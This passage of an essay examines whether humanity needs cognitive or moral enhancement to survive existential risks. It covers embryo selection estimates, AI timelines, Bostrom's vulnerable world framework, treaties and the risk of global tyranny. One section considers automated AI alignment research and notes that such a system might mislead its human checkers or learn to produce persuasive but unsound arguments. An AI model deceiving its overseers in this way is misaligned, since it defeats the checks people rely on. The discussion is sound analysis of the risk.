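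Torres had already called the transhumanist route the safest one available in the 2009 paper signed "Philippe Verdoux", which is on Torres's list of publications. Torres has since become a critic of the movement, but that doesn't make the argument any better or worse.

Torres (2016), in *A New Doomsday Argument*, supports the premise by comparing humans to chipmunks. A chipmunk can't form the concept of an electron, and it has no idea that supernovae or gamma-ray bursts could kill it. Human brains also evolved, so they presumably have limits of their own. According to Philosophy Now's *The Future of Philosophy is CYBORG*, the philosopher Colin McGinn similarly claims that many old philosophical problems have solutions that human minds can't reach.

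It is hard to see what could count as evidence for such a danger. Nobody can give an example, because anyone able to describe the danger would already have the concept. The chipmunk comparison makes it plausible that there are things people can't understand, but not that any of them is about to kill us. Unlike chipmunks, people can also run trials and keep records for later generations, which lets them detect dangers they don't understand. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind showed that citrus fruit cured scurvy, long before anyone had the concept of a vitamin.

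Torres responds to the objection that humanity has already survived for a very long time by arguing that only survivors can look back on such a record, so we can learn nothing useful from it about some kinds of risk. This goes too far. The limits on the rate of natural extinction that Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall calculated, described earlier, hold up fairly well against this bias, and they cover every natural cause, including any that nobody can conceive of. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Bostrom considered a harder case, disasters that would destroy whole planets. If these were common, observers would probably live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that such disasters are rare.

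We could still create inconceivable dangers, because past survival is weak evidence about the safety of things people have never done. Torres imagines an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider whose risks can be recognized only with a theory that doesn't yet exist. If scientists could develop the theory in ten years, faster research would help. Torres concludes that if no human could ever understand it, we would have a strong argument for building a superintelligence, which wouldn't require changing anybody's brain.

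The argument also gives us no way to tell how much enhancement would be enough. Understanding Concept C might take five more IQ points or five hundred, and cleverer scientists might run the fatal experiment sooner. The argument is a reason to doubt that our list of dangers is complete, but it gives very little reason to think that a particular treatment would save us. Supporters have a better case with dangers that people can already describe but may not be clever enough to solve.

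### What choosing an embryo can do

Clinics already choose embryos to avoid inherited diseases, so most proposals for raising intelligence start there. Choosing for intelligence would work like this:

1. Doctors give a woman hormones so that several eggs ripen at once, then collect the eggs and fertilise them.
2. After about five days, a technician removes a few cells from each embryo. *How to have Polygenically Screened Children* says that an embryo can lose up to about ten with little or no measurable effect on its development.
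3. A laboratory reads the DNA in those cells at many places where people differ.
4. A computer gives each embryo a polygenic score, which adds up thousands of tiny genetic effects. Researchers estimate these effects by comparing the DNA and test results of large numbers of people.
5. Doctors transfer the embryo with the highest score. If it doesn't lead to a birth, they try the next one.

The average gain, compared with picking an embryo at random, is roughly

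gain in IQ points = *c* × 15 × √(*R*² / 2).

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, a measure of how much scores vary across the population. *R*² is the share of the variation in IQ that the polygenic score accounts for, and the formula halves it because siblings have half the genetic variance of the population. *c* measures how far the best embryo is likely to be above the average one, and is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

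*Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) assumed that predicted IQ would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points among a couple's embryos. In the formula, that means the score accounts for half of all the variation in IQ. The paper estimated an average gain of 11.5 points from choosing one embryo in ten. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the paper, compares this gain to the difference between a clerical and a professional job.

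No such score existed. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility*, used theory, simulations and real data to work out what parents could gain from the scores then available. With the number of embryos that a couple typically gets, the answer was about 2.5 IQ points. The formula gives similar results:

| Embryos to choose from | Score accounts for 50% of variation | 14% | 4.9% |
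|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 points | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 6.1 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 10.0 | 5.9 |

The last two columns use figures from *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critical post on a genetics blog. It gives 4.9 per cent for the scores available at the time and, based on a large study of siblings, takes 14 per cent as the most that scores of this type could reach. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* gives a higher maximum, nine points from ten embryos, because it assumes that common genetic variants account for a third of the variation. By either estimate, this type of score could not yield 11.5 points.

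These are averages, and a single family could easily see no benefit. Karavani and colleagues, who stress how widely the results vary, also studied 28 large families whose children had already grown up. They looked at height, which DNA predicts better than IQ. According to Science News' *Why screening DNA for 'designer babies' probably won't work*, the child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only seven of the families, and was shorter than the family's average in five.

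### What the newer evidence adds

Scores have improved since 2019, but some of the improvement doesn't help in choosing embryos. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs*, a 2025 paper by researchers at King's College London, reports that scores can now predict up to 11 per cent of the variation in cognitive abilities among unrelated people. By the formula, that would mean a gain of 5.4 points from choosing among ten embryos.

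But part of that accuracy comes from differences between families. Children from richer homes may do better on tests and also tend to carry certain variants, so a score can pick up the effect of the home. That effect doesn't help predict differences between a couple's embryos, which would all grow up in the same home. King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict* reports that for cognitive and educational outcomes, about half of the prediction came from differences between families. Without that half, the gain is roughly three or four points, not much more than Karavani and colleagues found.

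Some companies claim more accurate scores, but outsiders can't check the figures of firms that keep their methods secret. Even if a score accounted for 20 per cent of the variation in IQ, with no family effects mixed in, using it to choose from ten embryos would add only about seven IQ points.

Failed pregnancies lower the gain further. The developers of *PEStimate*, an online calculator for disease risks, found that earlier models had exaggerated the benefits of screening by assuming that the chosen embryo always leads to a birth. Allowing for failures also lowers the expected IQ gain, by about a quarter if each of ten embryos has an even chance of becoming a child.

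Clinical research on polygenic embryo screening is at an early stage. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, calls the technique experimental and notes that most of the data come from models. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, which examined breast cancer scores, found mostly modest differences between embryos and doesn't support routine use of screening on its own. Professional societies have warned that the technique isn't ready for clinics, according to *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*.

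A few points could still matter if enough people gained them. About one person in 740 has an IQ above 145. If every couple selected embryos and their children gained three points on average, the share of people above 145 would nearly double in the next generation. With a gain of 11.5 points, it would rise more than ninefold. But if only one child in a hundred gained three points, it would rise by less than 1 per cent. Most parents would therefore have to use IVF before embryo selection made much difference to humanity's prospects. Recruiting talented people who are already alive would be easier. If the same distribution holds worldwide, about 11 million people have IQs above 145, and very few of them work on preventing catastrophe.

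### Ten rounds, gene editing and implants

Shulman and Bostrom expected ordinary embryo selection to have "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over fifty years. They expected much larger effects from iterated embryo selection, which would become possible if scientists could turn stem cells into eggs and sperm. A laboratory could then choose the best embryos, grow their stem cells into eggs and sperm within about six months, combine these into new embryos, and repeat the process. Ten rounds might take five years, since each generation would not have to grow up before the next was made.

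Torres reports their estimate that ten rounds of choosing one embryo in ten could add up to 130 IQ points. That would produce people unlike anyone who has ever lived, so it counts as radical enhancement, unlike a single round. The estimate assumes that a score learned from ordinary people would still work far outside the range anyone has studied. With the 4.9 per cent score, ten times one round's gain is 36 points, which would still be an enormous change, though the real figure would probably be lower because each round uses up some of the variation that the score can detect.

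Scientists can't yet make human eggs and sperm in this way. The EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* cites a median forecast from the website Metaculus for the first birth from such cells, which was 2036 in one version and 2033 in a later one. Parents may also not want to use the process, because it would leave a child less closely related to them. In three surveys, between 13 and 28 per cent of respondents approved of testing embryos for intelligence at all. Shulman and Bostrom point out that IVF was similarly unpopular until the first IVF baby was born in 1978.

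Germline editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that later generations inherit the change. *Embryo Editing* notes that doctors could edit a single embryo, while selection needs many embryos to choose from. It recommends an analysis by Visscher and colleagues (2025), who modelled what editing many genetic variants at once could do. Nobody has shown that editing can raise intelligence in people. Scientists would first have to find out which of thousands of variants cause differences in intelligence, and then make many edits without harmful mistakes.

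There is even less evidence that brain-computer interfaces can raise intelligence. Implants have restored some paralysed people's ability to move a cursor or produce speech, but none has made a healthy person better at solving hard scientific problems.

### Smarter people to deal with smarter machines

The most specific recent case for making people more intelligent concerns artificial intelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that nobody knows how to give safe goals to a machine far more intelligent than people. They think the first serious failure would kill everyone, so researchers would have no chance to learn from it. They want governments to halt the development of such machines worldwide, and they favour using the time to make people more intelligent.

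Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who used to work at the same institute, compared the possible methods in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024). He considers genetic changes made before birth the most likely to work. He wants to produce people much better at hard problems than today's best researchers, which a gain of three points wouldn't achieve.

In this argument, the halt keeps people alive, and a halt requires no enhancement. Greater intelligence becomes important when humanity wants to end the halt and build the machines safely. Yudkowsky and Soares treat enhancement as a promising way to reach that point, so they present it as the best bet rather than a necessity. Showing that it is necessary would take two more premises: that unenhanced people will never work out how to build the machines safely, and that no halt can last. Someone who accepted the first but not the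 second could conclude that humanity should never build the machines.

Whether present-day people could solve the problem is very uncertain. Researchers have worked on it seriously for only a couple of decades, and for most of that time there were few of them, so it is too early to say that ordinary researchers have failed. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that most difficult sciences advance by trial and error, but this problem must be solved on the first try. If they are right, slightly more ordinary researchers may not be enough, but it doesn't follow that people with higher IQs would succeed on the first try.

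### The twenty-year wait

A child born in 2027 from an embryo chosen at the end of 2026 would turn twenty in 2047 and might finish a doctorate a few years later. If the first birth from laboratory-made eggs and sperm came in 2033 and a full ten rounds of iterated selection started straight away, the resulting children would turn twenty in about 2059.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It asked about a demanding form of artificial general intelligence, a system better than nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.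 Even on these fairly slow forecasts, there is a substantial chance that such a system will arrive before the first selected children finish their training.

The AI Futures Project expects much faster progress. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimates that the length of task AI systems can complete doubles every four to four and a half months. If that continued for three years, systems that can now do a day's work could do one to two years' work. The trend might break, and completing long tasks is not the same as general intelligence. But if the trend holds even roughly, a child conceived now would still be a toddler when AI systems could carry out whole research projects.

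Augmentation before birth can therefore help with this danger only if AI progress is slow or governments agree to a halt of about 25 years. That is why supporters of the plan would so value a treatment that worked in adults, although they have the least evidence for it. A shorter halt could still be useful, since existing researchers could keep working and governments could write better rules.

A halt that long raises the same difficulty as the wait for moral bioenhancement, because whatever protects people in the meantime might keep working afterwards. Supporters can reply that a halt probably gets harder to maintain as computers become cheaper and more people learn how to build the machines. If so, the halt provides limited time, and it would be sensible to start slow projects early. The next section discusses how governments might enforce a halt.

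### Letting machines do the research

AI systems might supply the missing intelligence instead. In 2023 OpenAI said it wanted to build an automated researcher, roughly as capable as a human one, to work on keeping more powerful systems under control. People could run thousands of copies of it and improve it within months. If this worked, premise 4 would be false, and nobody would need to have their brain altered.

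The main objection is that people would have to trust the machine's work. A system able to solve the problem might also be able to mislead the people checking its answers, even if it weren't hostile. If its developers trained it on the approval of human reviewers, it might learn to produce arguments that reviewers find convincing, whether or not they are sound.

Checking a solution is often easier than finding one. A computer can verify every step of a formal proof, and researchers can plant deliberate errors to see whether a system reports them. But no formal proof can show that a machine will behave well in circumstances its designers never considered unless somebody has first correctly defined "behaving well". Hypothetically, if a machine produced a thousand safety results, 2 per cent of them contained a dangerous mistake, and human reviewers caught 95 per cent of those mistakes, one of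 the twenty dangerous results would still get through. In most sciences somebody would find and correct it later, but Yudkowsky and Soares think there may be no chance to do so in this case.

Enhanced people would also need watching. A person with an IQ of 200 could deceive ordinary colleagues too, and might want things they don't. She would at least have a human body and upbringing, and people have long experience of judging one another's motives. But developers can copy, test and switch off an AI system in ways that nobody should treat a person. AI assistance would also be available far sooner than enhanced people. Relying on it is uncomfortable, but when progress is fast, it may be the only form of the plan that is ready in time.

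### Whether more intelligence would make things worse

Persson and Savulescu warn, as the previous section noted, that cognitive enhancement speeds up science and so brings the means of mass harm within reach sooner. Torres cites a calculation by Bostrom of how large this effect could be. If all of the world's 10 million scientists became 1 per cent better at thinking, science would speed up about as much as if 100,000 more scientists had joined them. The extra research would include work on dangerous pathogens as well as on vaccines.

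Whether faster science is more dangerous depends on what else speeds up. Suppose that scientists will learn to make a terrible virus in twenty years and develop a reliable defence in thirty, and that the risk of catastrophe is 1 per cent a year in between:

| What enhancement speeds up | Virus possible after | Defence ready after | Risk in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 years | 30 years | 10% |
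| All research, to twice the speed | 10 years | 15 years | 5% |
| Only the dangerous research | 10 years | 30 years | 18% |

If enhancement doubles the speed of all research, the risk is halved, for the same reason that faster growth reduced it in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. The bottom row could come true even if nobody favoured dangerous research, if the defence depended on treaties and inspections that took thirty years to set up however clever the scientists were. Persson and Savulescu's warning is therefore strongest when politics delays the defences. The extra intelligence could be directed towards defences first, but somebody would have to persuade governments, companies and the enhanced researchers to do that.

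Another reply, which Harris made in the dispute over moral bioenhancement, is that clearer thinking improves people's morals. Pinker similarly connects falling violence in the later twentieth century with rising IQ scores, arguing that abstract reasoning helps people see things from someone else's point of view. Torres finds this plausible for some religious extremists but not for everyone. Ted Kaczynski, a Harvard-educated mathematician, killed three people with homemade bombs. Some people who want humanity gone for the sake of the environment accurately understand the damage humans do, and teaching them more about it might only strengthen their resolve.

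Torres calls cognitive enhancement a "mixed bag" as a defence against malice but thinks it would work better against mistakes. People with higher IQs tend to be healthier and live longer, and one explanation is that they make fewer mistakes that lead to illness and accidents. This is indirect evidence at best, because avoiding a car crash is very different from running a virus laboratory safely. A clever team may also take on riskier work because it trusts its own judgement.

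Whether enhancement reduces the total risk depends on how much of the danger comes from mistakes and how much from malice. Suppose that it cuts the risk from mistakes by 30 per cent but raises the risk from malice by 20 per cent, because malicious people become more capable too. A total risk of 1 per cent a year would then fall to 0.95 per cent if it came equally from both, but rise to 1.1 per cent if four-fifths of it came from malice. Nobody has measured either effect, so an advocate of enhancement can't yet rule out the second result.

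## Whether institutions and restraint could do the work instead

Treaties, policing and careful choices about research leave people's bodies and brains as they are. If these measures could keep humanity safe, the claim that humanity needs transhumanism would be false, however useful it might be to make people cleverer or kinder. Relying on them is easy to defend if technology stays fairly safe, so the case that matters most is a world in which somebody will eventually invent something terrible.

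Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided one through luck. A nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Governments could have closed physics departments and confiscated windows, but students would eventually have worked out the secret, and a few of those who learned it would have used it on cities.

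His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. This is the present state of the world, and it has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everybody condemns.
- Nobody can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
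- People and governments have the usual wide range of human motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the *apocalyptic residual*.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. That would be worse than both world wars together, but well short of existential catastrophe. The hypothesis could therefore be true even if humanity would survive without any of the remedies. Bostrom leaves open whether it is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

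### Four ways to protect a vulnerable world

Bostrom considers four responses: restricting technology, changing people's preferences, preventive policing and global governance. Which one helps depends on the danger:

| Danger | Bostrom's example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A few people can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Preventive policing, plus global governance if some states refuse to police |
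| Powerful states gain by attacking first | Missile submarines become easy to find, so neither side can count on striking back | Global governance |
| Millions of people each gain from doing a little harm | Greenhouse gases warm the planet several times more than they really do | Global governance and ordinary regulation |
| Everyone believes a technology is safe, and everyone is wrong | A physics experiment converts the Earth into a strange form of matter | Caution and risk assessment, which may not be enough |

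Only changing preferences could involve altering people, and Bostrom expects little from it against the apocalyptic residual. Suppose that a thousand people would use a new weapon to destroy civilisation, but nobody knows how many of them it would take. Bostrom suggests treating each tenfold range as roughly equally likely, so that 1 to 10 is as likely as 10 to 100 or 100 to 1,000. Halving the group to 500 then prevents disaster only if the weapon needs between 501 and 1,000 people. That covers

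log 2 / log 1,000 ≈ 0.10,

or 10 per cent, of the cases in which the original thousand would have been enough. If the group starts at a million, halving it removes only 5 per cent of the risk. (Halving the number of dangerous people did more in the earlier example about moral enhancement, because each of them had only a tiny chance of acting in any year. Here Bostrom is thinking of people who will act as soon as they can.)

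Preferences matter more when only a few people or governments hold the power. Bostrom notes that a dangerous first-strike weapon would be much less alarming if the rival states got along as well as Finland and Sweden do. Laboratories could also screen applicants while a new technique still needs specialists and expensive equipment. Neither requires drugs or genetic modification. Finland and Sweden became good neighbours through history and politics, and screening changes who gets the job without changing anyone's character. So even the response that leaves room for enhancement can take forms that don't use it.

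*Preventive policing* means catching people before they act. In its most extreme form, which Bostrom calls the High-tech Panopticon, everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. Software scans for suspicious behaviour, and officers can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that the system would take less than 1 per cent of world output if it cost about $140 per person a year.

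The objection that good vaccines or masks would make all this unnecessary amounts to doubting that black balls, in Bostrom's sense, exist. That doubt is reasonable. If such defences were enough, civilisation would survive the technology by default, so it wouldn't be a black ball. How fast a defence reaches people still matters, since one attacker could release a virus long before factories had produced enough masks for everybody.

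Much milder measures would protect against particular dangers. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so nobody else would need to own a synthesis machine. Governments could check the backgrounds of people who work with the most dangerous germs, and pay for better air filters and disease monitoring. These measures would require monitoring only some laboratories and their customers.

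*Global governance* is for dangers that states create themselves. An institution strong enough to enforce a ban on a first-strike weapon would make the problem simple, but the Cold War gives reason to doubt that states would create such an institution in time. Both superpowers accepted that the nuclear danger was real, yet they held about 70,000 warheads in 1986, and decades of negotiation produced only limited disarmament. Scholars disagree about how lucky the world was to avoid a nuclear war between them. One estimate Bostrom cites puts the chance of avoiding it at below 50 per cent, while Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, who study international security, think the risk was always very low. Still, treaties have helped limit nuclear weapons to nine states, and nobody has used one in war since 1945.

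Bostrom concludes that very effective policing and global governance together would be enough to stabilise most vulnerabilities, even if human motives stay as varied as they are now. His framework therefore counts against the claim that humanity needs enhancement, although it describes a very dangerous world. The exceptions may include dangers that everyone overlooks, which can't be policed but which more intelligent researchers might notice. However, as the last section explained, cleverer scientists might also reach the fatal experiment sooner.

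### Mapping the dangers in advance

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Milan Ćirković proposes two additions to Bostrom's list. Together with Rakić, he has also argued for voluntary moral enhancement, but here he looks for something less ambitious. He calls the two proposals modest because they require neither a "deep restructuring of human nature" nor tools that a tyrant could misuse.

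The first is to stop treating invention as a matter of chance. Many strategy games have a "technology tree", a chart of which inventions make which others possible. Ćirković wants researchers to build one for the real world, including technologies that known physics allows but nobody has made yet. Governments could then avoid the branches that lead to black balls. He compares this to car repair. An owner who doesn't understand engines might give up on finding the fault among thousands of parts, but a mechanic knows what each group of parts does and which tend to fail.

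The comparison makes the plan look more feasible than it is, because mechanics have seen thousands of broken cars, while there is no known case of a civilisation destroyed by its own invention. Ćirković responds to the objection that the task is too complex by citing confident predictions that turned out wrong, such as Orville Wright's that no aeroplane would ever fly from New York to Paris. He admits that this doesn't show the problem can be solved. Even a rough map might be useful, since people could agree to avoid a few clearly dangerous branches without mapping the rest.

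A good map of the inventions most likely to end civilisation would also be dangerous to publish. In Bostrom's story of the easy nuclear bomb, the physicist Leo Szilard has to explain the danger to persuade his colleagues to keep quiet, and explaining it spreads the secret. A public map would do the same on a larger scale. The mapmakers would have to keep parts of it secret, which would make their work harder for others to check.

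Ćirković also proposes reducing the number of people who want to destroy civilisation. He thinks totalitarianism creates many such people, and calls this the Ye Wenjie effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. During China's Cultural Revolution, Ye sees Red Guards beat her father to death. She comes to despise humanity and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If real people react similarly, heavy surveillance could start a vicious circle by radicalising some citizens, which leads states to increase surveillance further.

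The mechanism is plausible, but a novel is weak evidence of how common it is. Ye's main ally in the book is an American billionaire whom environmental ideology has turned against humanity. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons, formed in a democracy, and Kaczynski grew up in one. Reducing tyranny would be worth doing anyway, but Bostrom calculates that even halving the apocalyptic residual would remove only a small part of the risk from a weapon that a handful of people could use. Ćirković replies that this would still buy time.

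### Choosing what to invent, and when

Bostrom thinks stopping all technological progress is hopeless, and the conditions for doing it permanently, discussed earlier, are very hard to meet. He also thinks a permanent stop would itself be an existential catastrophe, the judgement that Cremer and Kemp reject. He favours *differential technological development*, slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This makes sense even if every possible invention will eventually arrive, because the order in which they arrive still matters.

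In the earlier example of a virus that arrives ten years before the defence against it, a risk of 1 per cent a year added up to about 10 per cent. If funding agencies delayed the virus by five years and brought the defence forward by three, the gap would shrink from ten years to two, and the risk to 2 per cent. This would not require a permanent ban. Bostrom's own example is laser separation of uranium, which he advises scientists not to work on because it would make bomb material easier to produce and nuclear power only slightly cheaper.

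It is often hard to tell which technologies are protective. Research on how a virus spreads helps people make both vaccines and weapons. And if no defence is possible, developing technologies in a different order only postpones the danger. Differential development therefore works best for getting through a dangerous period, and if the danger is permanent, something else must follow it.

Bill Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, wanted firmer restraint. *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (Joy, 2000) argues that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics are more dangerous than twentieth-century weapons for two reasons. Their products might copy themselves, so a single accident could spread everywhere. Companies also develop these technologies for profit, whereas governments developed nuclear weapons in their own laboratories and could keep some control over them.

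Joy concludes that the only realistic choice is *relinquishment*, which means limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He considers two alternatives and rejects both. He argues that settling space in a hurry would leave most people behind, and the settlers might bring the danger with them. Defensive shields, in his view, would arrive too late and could be as harmful as the threats. For example, the engineer Eric Drexler had proposed an artificial immune system for the whole biosphere, but Joy fears that it might attack the biosphere itself.

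*Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, a reply published in May 2000, calls this unrealistic. Events since then have exposed a different weakness. Joy thought the breakthrough needed for nanotechnological "assemblers", machines that build things molecule by molecule, was quite likely within twenty years, but it did not come. Genetic research, also on his list, allowed companies to design COVID-19 vaccines within weeks of seeing the virus's genome, and public vaccination to begin before the end of 2020. A broad ban in 2000 might have prevented that while protecting people from machines nobody knew how to build. This is a good argument for keeping bans narrow, but not for having none, since a ban on making smallpox more contagious would have hindered medicine very little.

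Joy acknowledges the main obstacle, writing that choosing what to give up would be much easier if humanity had gained more collective wisdom over the past few thousand years. A supporter of enhancement could take this as an admission that ordinary people aren't capable of making these choices. There is some historical evidence of how well they have made them.

### What people have managed so far

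The clearest success is the Montreal Protocol. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In 1987 governments agreed to cut production of the chemicals causing it, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators and spray cans. Every member of the United Nations has since joined. The 2022 *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, published by the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, found that countries had phased out about 99 per cent of the substances the protocol controls. It projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world and by around 2066 over the Antarctic.

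The protocol also survived a violation. In 2018 scientists measuring the atmosphere reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. Scientists could detect the violation without monitoring every factory because they could measure the gas in the air.

Ozone depletion was a case of many people each doing a little harm. Bostrom thinks regulation can work against this kind of danger without intensive surveillance. It was also an easy case, because only a few companies made most of the CFCs and they could develop substitutes. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Bostrom notes that CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, so the problem could have been much worse if industry had needed far more of them.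 Carbon dioxide comes from almost every part of the economy, and governments have made much less progress in reducing it.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, shows how restraint can fail. It was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons, but it provided for no inspections, as Ali Nouri and Christopher Chyba explain in their chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008). The Soviet Union signed it and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The authorities blamed bad meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth only in 1992.

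Governments began work on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention in 1991, but the United States withdrew its support in July 2001. It argued that the proposed rules wouldn't reveal cheating and would put military and commercial secrets at risk. Nouri and Chyba think inspections would strengthen the treaty but agree that biology is unusually hard to inspect. Making a nuclear bomb requires large plants that are difficult to hide, and international inspectors can monitor more than a thousand nuclear facilities. Germs can be grown without such plants, and some bacteria can double in number every twenty minutes.

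This case gives the necessity claim some support, because a major power promised to give up a terrible weapon and secretly made more of it. But it doesn't show that unenhanced people can never control biological weapons. The treaty had no inspectors, and nobody has tried a version with them. Most countries that joined appear to have kept their word, and Nouri and Chyba find very few modern attacks by terrorists. It isn't clear whether terrorists have lacked the will or the skill. If they have lacked the skill, cheaper biotechnology will make the record less reassuring.

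Asteroids are a simpler problem because nobody benefits from an impact. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across within ten years, and in 2011 it announced that it had passed that figure. It missed a later target set by Congress, to find 90 per cent of those over 140 metres by 2020, and had found fewer than half by the mid-2020s. In September 2022 it crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one, and shortened its orbital period by about half an hour. These efforts show that unenhanced people can foresee a disaster and prepare for it. They are weak evidence that people can restrain one another, since a single country could do most of the work.

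Scientists have also held back from making heritable changes to human DNA. In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Other scientists condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis et al., 2020) found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy. Through 2025, nobody outside He's project had publicly confirmed the birth of a child from an edited embryo.

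This restraint is recent and has not been seriously tested, because editing is still too risky for most parents to want. The test will come if editing becomes safe and can give children a large advantage. The case is awkward for both sides of the dispute, because scientists are refusing to use a technology that some transhumanists think humanity needs. Lasting restraint would be evidence that societies can give up a tempting technology, but if the restraint breaks down, enhancement will spread whether or not anyone needs it for survival.

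Artificial intelligence provides a more recent example. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the White House that independent experts would help test their systems before release, and that they would share information about risks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to define an intolerable level of risk, and not to develop or release any system whose risk it couldn't keep below that level. Both sets of promises are voluntary, and neither includes an agreement on how fast to develop AI. The companies still conceded more than competitors usually do, though such promises become harder to keep once they cost the companies money.

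### Could the cure be permanent tyranny?

The usual objection to using surveillance and world government to stop dangerous people is that the same powers could support a permanent dictatorship. Bostrom acknowledges that if a state built a surveillance system and left it switched off, a later government could turn it on, which he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". And if the wrong people captured a world government, they might never allow an experiment that could reveal a better way to live.

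In another chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the economist Bryan Caplan gives the most careful account of how this could happen. He argues that the totalitarian states of the twentieth century didn't last because their leadership changed, rather than because their people rebelled or their economies failed. Stalin and Mao were secure even while millions starved, and both ruled until they died. But Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping dropped most of Mao's policies, and Gorbachev's reforms ran out of control. These regimes kept choosing successors who had stopped believing in the system, largely because party officials could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier.

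A totalitarian regime could isolate itself, but it would then fall behind its rivals, who might eventually overthrow it. Caplan infers that totalitarianism would be far more stable if it covered the whole world, because officials would have nothing better to compare it with and it could stagnate without rivals to threaten it. In his view, people who exaggerate other dangers to justify a world government could bring about something worse. In a 2008 Econlib post, he says that world totalitarianism is probably more likely than most people think.

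He offers rough probabilities that such an order will appear within a thousand years and then last for at least another thousand:

| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None, given all he knows | 5% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
| Genetic screening for personality is cheap and accurate, and parents decide how to use it | 3% |
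| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |

These are guesses, as he says, but they help in weighing the dangers against each other. By his estimates, moving from many countries to one raises the chance of lasting tyranny by about 25 percentage points. Assume that such a tyranny would be as bad as an existential catastrophe. If humanity faced Ord's one-in-six risk every century for a thousand years without a world government, its chance of catastrophe would be 84 per cent. A world government that cut the risk to 1 per cent a century would lower that chance to 10 per cent, and this 74-point reduction would outweigh the added risk of tyranny. But if the risk were already 1 per cent a century, even removing it completely would lower the chance of catastrophe by only 10 points, less than the 25-point increase in the chance of tyranny. The case for world government therefore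 depends heavily on how dangerous the world would be without it.

Caplan doubts that better surveillance would make totalitarian rule last longer, because such states were already very good at crushing ordinary dissent. He worries more about technologies that solve the problem of succession: brain scans that expose doubters within the party, drugs that make people docile, genetic selection for obedience, and longer lives for dictators. Several of these closely resemble enhancements that transhumanists recommend. If the risk of permanent tyranny is a reason to reject relying on institutions, it is also a reason to fear any programme in which governments alter their citizens' motives. Caplan would leave such technologies to individuals and watch governments closely.

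Caplan reports that Bostrom replied, in correspondence, that a *democratic* world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present arrangement does. Caplan agrees that a world government would probably begin democratically, but he thinks it would have at least a modest chance of decaying, with no free country left outside to help. Bostrom also suggested that whoever first mastered a technology such as artificial intelligence or nanotechnology might conquer everyone else. If so, keeping many separate countries wouldn't guarantee safety either. Caplan thought in 2008 that no country could keep such a lead long enough.

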